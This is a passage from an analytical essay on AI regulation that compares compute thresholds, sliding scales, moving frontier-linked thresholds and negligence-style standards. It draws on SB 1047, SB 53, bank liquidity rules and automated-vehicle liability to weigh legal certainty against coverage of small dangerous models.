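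American health-insurance law shows how a small drafting choice can turn a notch into something close to a kink. According to Garicano and colleagues, firms with more than 50 full-time employees that offered no coverage could owe $2,000 for each employee beyond the first 30. A firm that hired its 51st employee could go from owing nothing to owing $42,000. Exempting the first 50 employees would have cut that jump to $2,000, and exempting none would have raised it to $102,000.

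Many duties in AI law cannot be graduated in this way. A company either reports an incident or does not, and an engineer who discovers a danger either has legal protection from retaliation or does not. A law could vary the deadline for a report or the detail it requires, but it would still need to set a point at which the obligation to report begins.

Starting the burden at zero may also be less smooth in practice than in theory. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, an analysis of South African tax records, found that people and firms seem to treat the point where tax first rises above zero like a notch, although only the rate changes there. A developer might similarly try to stay unregulated, because even tiny formal duties would require it to hire a compliance officer or deal with an unfamiliar agency. If regulators want a gentle slope, they may do better to give every developer a trivial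 duty, such as declaring its compute, so that no developer goes from having no duties to having some.

The bigder difficulty is deciding what the scale should measure, since one based on compute would still miss B. A scale based on risk would give B substantial duties, but someone would first have to measure every model's risk. Developers might also be tempted to aim for a slightly lower risk score instead of a slightly smaller training run. A safety buffer, which sets the trigger well below the level of ability considered dangerous, makes such small manipulations less harmful.

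### Combining several criteria

A law can also use several measures at once, and the result depends on whether a system must meet all of them or only one. Suppose that compute and a benchmark test each identify 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that requires a model to meet both measures would cover 36% of dangerous models and 4% of harmless ones, while a law that requires only one would cover 84% of dangerous models and 36% of harmless ones.

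| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 60% | 20% |
| Both criteria must be met | 36% | 4% |
| Either criterion is enough | 84% | 36% |

In reality both measures tend to miss small specialised models, so their errors would overlap. "Either" would then cover somewhat fewer than 84% of the dangerous models and "both" would cover more than 36%, but "either" would still cover more than "both". American states require developers to meet both compute and revenue thresholds before they impose their heavier duties, which keeps the burden low but leaves out more of the dangerous models.

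Before 2019, the full liquidity rule applied to banks with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank never reached the asset threshold, but it met the old foreign exposure threshold from the second quarter of 2020. The later rule for its category applied only to banks with both $100 billion in assets and $50 billion in short-term funding, and the bank reached the funding threshold three months before it failed.

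An "either" rule also makes bunching harder, since a company has to stay below every threshold to avoid coverage. F would be covered if it scored well on the benchmark, even though its developer had reduced its compute. B would be covered if the benchmark happened to test the specialised ability that makes it dangerous. The EU's power to designate models on several criteria works similarly, but an official applies it case by case.

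### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

Fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones. The regulator may then lack the staff to enforce the duties, or may impose them on models that have become ordinary. Kumar and Manning proposed comparing fixed thresholds with a "frontier-connected" threshold, which covers any model within a set distance of the largest training run so far. The regulator could reset this threshold every three months, using the largest run at the start of each period.

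Their forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. They allocate 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide that amount among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and run the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The median result is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.

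By contrast, a median of 14 to 16 new models a year fell within a factor of ten of the largest run. The figure of 165 is a running total, so a fair comparison would use only the new models in each year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | New that year above 10^25 | New that year above 10^26 | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
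| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The yearly figures for the fixed thresholds are approximate because they come from subtracting one median from the next. On this basis, the EU's threshold would cover about three times as many new models in 2028 as the moving threshold, a much smaller ratio than eleven to one.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. They had used data from those years to build the forecast, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would give. The intervals are also wide, at 7 to 35 for the moving line in 2028. The counts do not directly measure legal coverage, because some models are never sold in the EU and some companies may become covered by modifying another's model.

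A moving threshold is well suited to picking out the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues suggested using compute to identify the top 10 to 20, and a factor-of-ten rule would do roughly that each year without anyone amending the law. It would also avoid covering some models needlessly as older abilities become less dangerous.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works badly for models that are dangerous in absolute terms. In the table of ten models, J has the largest training run, at 60 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold would be 6 × 10^24. That covers four of the five dangerous models (E, F, H and J) and misses B. Suppose another company then trains a model with 200 × 10^24 operations. The threshold rises to 20 × 10^24, and the duties would not apply to newly released models just like E, F and H, although they would be just as dangerous. Of the five dangerous models,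 only J would still be covered.

If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the line in about a year and a half. If algorithms kept improving at the rate estimated before 2025, that model could perform like one trained today with four times as much compute. Kumar and Manning wrote that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. Helping someone make a known pathogen is a risk of the first kind, unless defences against it have improved.

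A company's duties would also depend on what its competitors do, and perhaps on training runs they have not announced. A developer just above the threshold might avoid the duties without changing its model, by delaying release until the regulator next reset the threshold.

A law could limit these problems by using a fixed threshold for light duties, such as declaring compute and reporting incidents, and a moving threshold for demanding ones, such as extensive testing for unprecedented dangers. F would remain subject to the light duties after the frontier advanced, provided the fixed threshold was below 9 × 10^24. Kumar and Manning suggested more general ways to handle the growing number of models above a threshold, either by reducing the burden on less risky models while expanding the regulator's capacity, or by excluding some models altogether.

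### Complexity and small firms

All these designs make the law harder to understand. Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when, including what the Federal Reserve called "cliff effects, and complicated definitions". The bank regularly hired consultants to help it prepare.

Legal advice costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue. If working out a model's tier takes $500,000 of legal work, that is 2.5% of revenue for a start-up with $20 million and 0.1% for a company with $500 million. The Pakistani evidence suggests that inexperienced firms would be at a further disadvantage, because people who understood the tax system less were more likely to end up in the ranges where they lost money. A complicated schedule could leave such firms paying for precautions that better-advised rivals had arranged to avoid.

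A single threshold can instead favour small firms, as it does in the French model, because their larger competitors carry the duties. Whether a graduated definition hurts small AI developers therefore depends on where the lowest tier starts and how much paperwork comes with it. A developer can enter one number on a form without a consultant, but would probably need one to compare five indicators, three phase-in dates and the size of a competitor's latest model.

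## Rules and standards compared

Tiers, sliding scales and moving thresholds are all rules. A legislature could instead adopt a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, for a regulator or court to apply case by case. This would appeal to anyone worried about dangerous systems that fall just below a threshold, because a standard sets no precise line for a company to keep its model under.

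### Kaplow's comparison of costs

The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. He asked who has to work out what the law should require, and when. With a rule, officials do that work once, in advance, so a rule usually takes more effort to write. With a standard, each company has to do some of the work when deciding how to behave, and a judge or regulator has to do it again afterwards. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

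Suppose a regulator wants developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. A detailed testing rule costs $20 million to research and write, and $0.1 million to apply in each case. A duty to test "with reasonable care" costs $2 million to enact and $1 million a case, mostly for experts and lawyers. With n cases, the two cost the same, in millions of dollars, when

20 + 0.1n = 2 + n

which gives n = 20. Below 20 cases the standard is cheaper, and above 20 the rule is.

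AI testing methods change quickly, so the regulator may have to rewrite the rule every two years. If each version costs $20 million, five versions cost $100 million over ten years, and the break-even point rises to about 109 cases, or 11 a year.

| Cases over ten years | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every two years | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.5 million | $100.5 million | $7 million |
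| 20 | $22 million | $102 million | $22 million |
| 100 | $30 million | $110 million | $102 million |
| 200 | $40 million | $120 million | $202 million |

Revising a rule may cost less than writing a new one. If officials can reuse most of their research and each of the four revisions costs $5 million, the rule breaks even at about 42 cases.

A "case" here includes every time a company pays for advice on what the law requires, even if nobody sues. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026. At these invented prices, that is enough to favour a rule even with full rewriting. But a company that trains several similar models may need legal advice only once for all of them, which could bring the number of cases below 11 a year. The choice between a rule and a standard may well be close for frontier AI.

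Kaplow argued that the cost of legal advice also affects behaviour, because people are more likely to comply if they can cheaply find out what the law requires before they act. A start-up that cannot afford $1 million of advice will guess what a standard requires, and a court's later interpretation, however wise, will come too late to improve the guess. Kaplow's model also assumes that everybody knows what compliance costs. In practice, a developer knows its own costs far better than a regulator does. Under a standard, it can therefore do less than it could afford and later claim that doing more would have been too expensive, an excuse that a fixed rule does not allow.

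Every developer has to work out whether a frontier law applies to it, and thousands of them can do so in a minute by checking a compute threshold. Only a few companies then have to work out which precautions are good enough. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours a rule for the law's scope and, at least while safety methods are young, a standard for its duties.

He also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule misses dangerous systems largely because it covers too few features, and its drafters can add more, as President Biden tried to do with a separate compute threshold for biological models. But drafters have to foresee the danger first, while a judge applying a standard can consider a feature that nobody had thought of.

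### What a standard can reach

Under American vehicle defect law, NHTSA can act against a Level 2 system that poses an unreasonable risk to safety without deciding whether the car is autonomous. This broad reach depends on the law's coverage of every motor vehicle as well as on the "unreasonable" risk standard. A duty of reasonable care that applied only to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25.

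Even a standard with a wide scope needs people who can apply it well. In an earlier example, a compute threshold covered 60% of dangerous models and wrongly covered 20% of harmless ones. Expert officials judging each model individually might catch 80% and wrongly flag 10%. An office with few specialists might catch 50% and wrongly flag 25%, which is worse than the threshold on both counts, and it would still have to examine every model.

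Standards often take effect late because courts usually apply them after someone has been hurt. Whether the delay matters depends on whether the company can pay for the harm. Suppose a precaution costs a carmaker $5 million a year and prevents one death a year, for which the carmaker would have to pay $10 million. Taking the precaution saves the carmaker money. But if juries assign it only a third of the blame, as the jury in the Key Largo case did, it would pay only $3.3 million for the death, and the precaution costs more than it saves unless the carmaker also fears punitive damages.

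A start-up with $200 million in assets could take a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm by $10 million. But the start-up can never pay more than $200 million, so its expected liability would fall by only $2 million, and it is better off doing nothing if the precaution costs more than that. Raising the damages would not help, because the company could not pay them.

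For harms of this size, somebody has to judge the precautions beforehand. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53 that waiting for stronger evidence of a risk could make it impossible to mitigate. Regulators can apply a standard before an accident happens. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, judged whether Tesla's system offered "at least an equivalent level of safety" before Tesla could sell it. But this approach requires the regulator to have experts in place before the product arrives, and the company has to wait for their answer.

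### Judging a computer as a driver

Jurors already know roughly what a careful driver does, so driving is unusually easy to govern with a standard. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose that courts treat the software as a limited kind of legal person, a "Computer Driver". It would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances.

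In the San Antonio crash, the Ford did not react to a stopped car that had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. Jurors could conclude from this that the Computer Driver was careless. They would not need experts to explain its code or design choices, though they might in a product defect lawsuit. In Kaplow's terms, borrowing the test for human drivers makes each case cheaper.

The proposal also addresses the division of power in American law between the federal government, which regulates vehicles as equipment, and the states, which regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that when equipment replaces the driver, responsibility for allocating liability could shift to the federal government. Calling the software a driver would keep that responsibility with the states.

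Level 2 cars are harder because the human shares the driving. After almost every crash, the maker can argue that the driver should have stepped in. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose limiting this argument with a statute that specifies when responsibility passes from the computer to the human and when a court may find the human partly to blame. Their rules for supervised driving depend on whether the car monitors the driver effectively and whether a reasonable person would have known to intervene.

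Suppose a supervising driver is injured when her car stops at a red light and then drives into traffic. If she had only a moment to react, the maker could not easily reduce her compensation by pointing to the instruction to pay attention. The authors warn that without such limits, the complexity of shared control could shield makers from claims that would succeed against a careless human.

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* argues against leaving the question of responsibility to judges because the technology is complicated, so courts in different states would take a long time and might reach inconsistent results. Kaplow's analysis favours rules for situations that recur often, as handovers of control do in crashes. The combined scheme uses an existing standard for how the car drives and new rules for who was responsible at each moment.

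Judging a Computer Driver by the standard of a careful human driver would lower the legal threshold but not remove it, since someone must still decide which software is a Computer Driver and which is only a driving aid. It would compensate the first victims but not protect them. It would also be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because jurors know how a careful driver approaches a stopped car but have no comparable picture of how a careful model answers questions about viruses.

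### Principles for frontier developers

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules and standards for frontier AI. It calls open-ended requirements, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", principles, and treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. A law can be specific about one requirement and vague about another, and it can state a principle that regulators and standards bodies later make specific.

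To decide how specific a requirement should be, they ask four main questions:

1. How well do people understand the risk?
2. Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
3. How much does legal certainty matter?
4. Do the companies' own interests already point the right way?

They then assessed nine safety practices that the British government had published. Some are ready for rules; for example, a regulator can already list the categories of information a developer must report about its model. Policies like those described earlier, in which companies set their own capability thresholds, are not ready, because experts disagree about which safeguards a given ability requires and companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

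Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to begin mainly with principles, oversee companies closely, urgently build up their own expertise, and add rules as good practice emerges. Close oversight could mean requiring a safety case before release, or even stationing regulators permanently in developers' offices. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, began with detailed rules and loosened them from the 1990s, after they had proved burdensome without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first, and that AI regulators have no such advantage.

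The recommendation rests on seven assumptions stated in the chapter. Four are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. The other three are that regulators lack expertise and information, that they can still assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty.

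Divergent interests do not clearly favour rules or principles. A company may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may also game a precise rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. The assumption about uncertainty is the weakest one here. Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of companies worth billions of dollars, and their regime would apply only to developers of frontier systems, with compute as the initial filter. The start-up with $20 million in revenue could not withstand years of doubt about what "acceptable risk" means, and the developer of a small distilled model would not be covered at all. Their principles specify what a covered company must do but do not solve the problem of deciding who is covered.

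The American states have adopted this approach only in part. They let large developers write their own safety frameworks, but none of the three has created an expert body that can reject a framework as inadequate. In the original proposal, the regulator's main job was to judge whether the frameworks were adequate.

### The duty of care in SB 1047

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 would have set a stronger standard, requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause disaster. Opponents said this meant proving that every possible use was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that, under the draft's express terms, the phrase did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but argues that the misreading probably helped get the phrase removed. The final text instead required "reasonable care", the ordinary test in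 negligence law.

Negligence law already expects everyone to take reasonable care, so the main change in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was in who could enforce that duty and when. The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before it began training, and prohibited it from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

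A court judging the developer's care would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison would have given developers some notice of what was expected, since they could read one another's published protocols. But used alone, it would have excused developers if the whole industry was equally careless, so the legislators had good reason not to make it decisive.

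Under the bill, the attorney general could seek a fine if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a model that cost $100 million to train could bring a first fine of up to $10 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the conduct, so in principle the state could have acted before anyone was hurt.

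The main dispute was how much enforcement should happen before harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators replaced prescriptive enforcement before harm with a "deterrence model", which would give developers an incentive to write robust protocols. Amendments went some way towards this, but Anthropic (2024) still worried about the mandatory audits, because auditors would have to measure compliance with language about "reasonable care". It nevertheless expected that the audits would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm.

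Anthropic was right that auditors are better at checking facts than at judging care. The bill partly addressed this by requiring protocols specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, so most of an audit would have compared the company's conduct with its own rules. The case for pure deterrence is weaker, because deterrence works on a rich company that expects to survive and pay but fails on the start-up in the earlier example. LawAI, a legal research group, viewed the safeguards in an earlier draft more favourably, concluding that they would substantially reduce the risks, at some cost.

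Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based on evidence about "the system's actual risks". The legislature then dropped the general duty of care from the successor, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates".

The veto message's objection about small, dangerous models applied to the final bill's scope, which was a rule, and not to its duty, which was a standard. An early version came closer to meeting that objection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A capable distilled model could have qualified under the second part. Legislators removed that part and added the $100 million cost test, which made the bill more predictable and its cutoff sharper.

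### Four ways to combine them

A legislature can use both rules and standards in one law. It can keep a compute threshold for expensive duties and add a residual duty, a general obligation that also binds companies below the threshold. Such a duty might forbid any developer to release a model that it knows, or should know, creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The threshold would then settle the common cases with little effort, and the residual duty would cover the rare ones.

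The drawback is that every developer has to consider the residual duty. If 500 small developers each spend $20,000 a year on advice about it, they spend $10 million in total, as much as ten full cases at the earlier price. Legislators can limit this by restricting the duty to a few extreme harms and requiring developers only to act on warning signs, not to run a testing programme. To enforce the duty before a disaster, the regulator would need the power to demand test results from companies below the threshold, and staff who can interpret them. SB 1047 included a small version of this idea in its whistleblower provisions, which protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk from any model, including one below the threshold.

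A presumption that either side can rebut, like the EU's, works badly below the threshold because officials have to produce the evidence while the developer holds the test results. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers in a band just below the threshold to give officials their evaluations on request. Officials would also need a deadline for deciding, since a presumption that stays in doubt for a year provides neither the certainty of a rule nor the protection of a standard.

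Anti-avoidance clauses target companies that arrange their affairs to escape a duty. SB 1047 would have required courts to ignore the separation between affiliated companies if they had "purposely and unreasonably" structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties or damages. The clause would have stopped a developer from putting a risky model into an empty subsidiary, but it would not have applied to a developer that trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.01 × 10^26.

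It is hard to write a clause for a developer that cuts a larger planned run, like F's developer in the table of ten invented models, and makes up the lost ability by a method the law does not count. Developers also use those methods to save money, so a regulator would have to prove the developer's purpose, usually from internal messages or an employee's testimony. Alternatively, the law could ignore purpose and count the substitute, for example by adding the compute used to generate training data, as the European Commission does when the data is not public.

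The remaining option is to let a regulator update the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed this power during SB 1047's passage, and the final bill required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027, subject to approval by a nine-member board. The board would have included specialists in AI safety, weapons and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, along with representatives of industry and the open-source community, but nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the old thresholds would have stayed in force.

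However, the agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million cost test, which a model still had to meet. No update could have covered the distilled model that cost $7 million to train, or a small biological model. As computing prices fell, the cost test would have exempted larger and larger models whatever the agency did. On the A100 processors used in earlier examples, $100 million buys about 1.1 × 10^26 operations at $1 per processor-hour and about 2.2 × 10^26 at 50 cents.

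The table shows what each design could do about model F and about model B, the small, specialised model whose danger is unrelated to its compute.

| Design | F | B | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold plus a residual duty | Covered by the general duty | Covered by the general duty | Power to demand test results; staff who can judge care before harm |
| Presumption rebuttable either way | Covered if officials prove the danger | Covered if officials notice it and prove the danger | Information about models below the line; deadlines; technical staff |
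| Anti-avoidance clause | Covered only if the developer replaced the lost compute by other means | Not covered | Internal documents, protected whistleblowers, a clear account of what counts as avoidance |
| Power to update the definition | Covered if the threshold falls below F's compute | Covered only by a very low threshold, or a new criterion | Engineers who follow the field; authority over every part of the definition |

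Three of the four need officials who understand AI models well, and the fourth, anti-avoidance, needs investigators. Fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than a fifth of the cost of the start-up's single training run. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the companies want the same people and can offer higher salaries. If a legislature adopts a hybrid without funding the staff, the standard may go unenforced, leaving only the compute threshold.

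### The case for keeping bright lines

A compute threshold lets a company's engineers work out its legal position before they order the processors. That certainty matters a great deal when a training run takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi could tell developers spending less than $100 million on compute that, whistleblower protections aside, "this law does not apply to you, at all". A lawyer could not give such an answer about a general duty not to create unreasonable risks.

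Bright lines also treat companies equally, because two developers that used the same amount of compute get the same duties whether or not officials like them. Schuett and colleagues, who favour principles for now, accept that principles can lead to bias and arbitrary decisions. This risk is greater with AI models than with most products, because models answer questions about politics and the government itself. An official with the power to stop "unreasonably risky" models could use it against a company whose chatbot has embarrassed a minister, and a court would struggle to tell the pretext from a genuine concern. A pretext is much harder to construct if the official can only check whether a model used more than 10^26 operations. Schauer makes the same point about a police officer enforcing a speed limit, though an official regulating AI may have more to gain.

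A vague duty is likely to hurt small developers most, especially careful ones. Schuett and colleagues note that companies respond to principles according to their appetite for risk, so some do too much and others too little. A cautious start-up may abandon a harmless model because its lawyers cannot rule out liability, while a reckless one releases a dangerous model. A threshold set well above what small developers spend exempts the cautious start-up entirely, so a large company can't threaten it with a complaint to a regulator.

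Defenders of bright lines would also say that legislators can respond to the problem of B by writing another rule for the danger they have learned about, such as a licence for models trained on particular kinds of pathogen data. Everyone will then know again what the law requires. A good regulator would have acted before the new rule arrived, but a poor one might have acted later.

These arguments are strongest when the duties above the threshold are heavy, such as a ban on release or a costly approval process, and weaker when the duties are light. For example, exempting a small company from the duties at California's compute threshold saves it very little.
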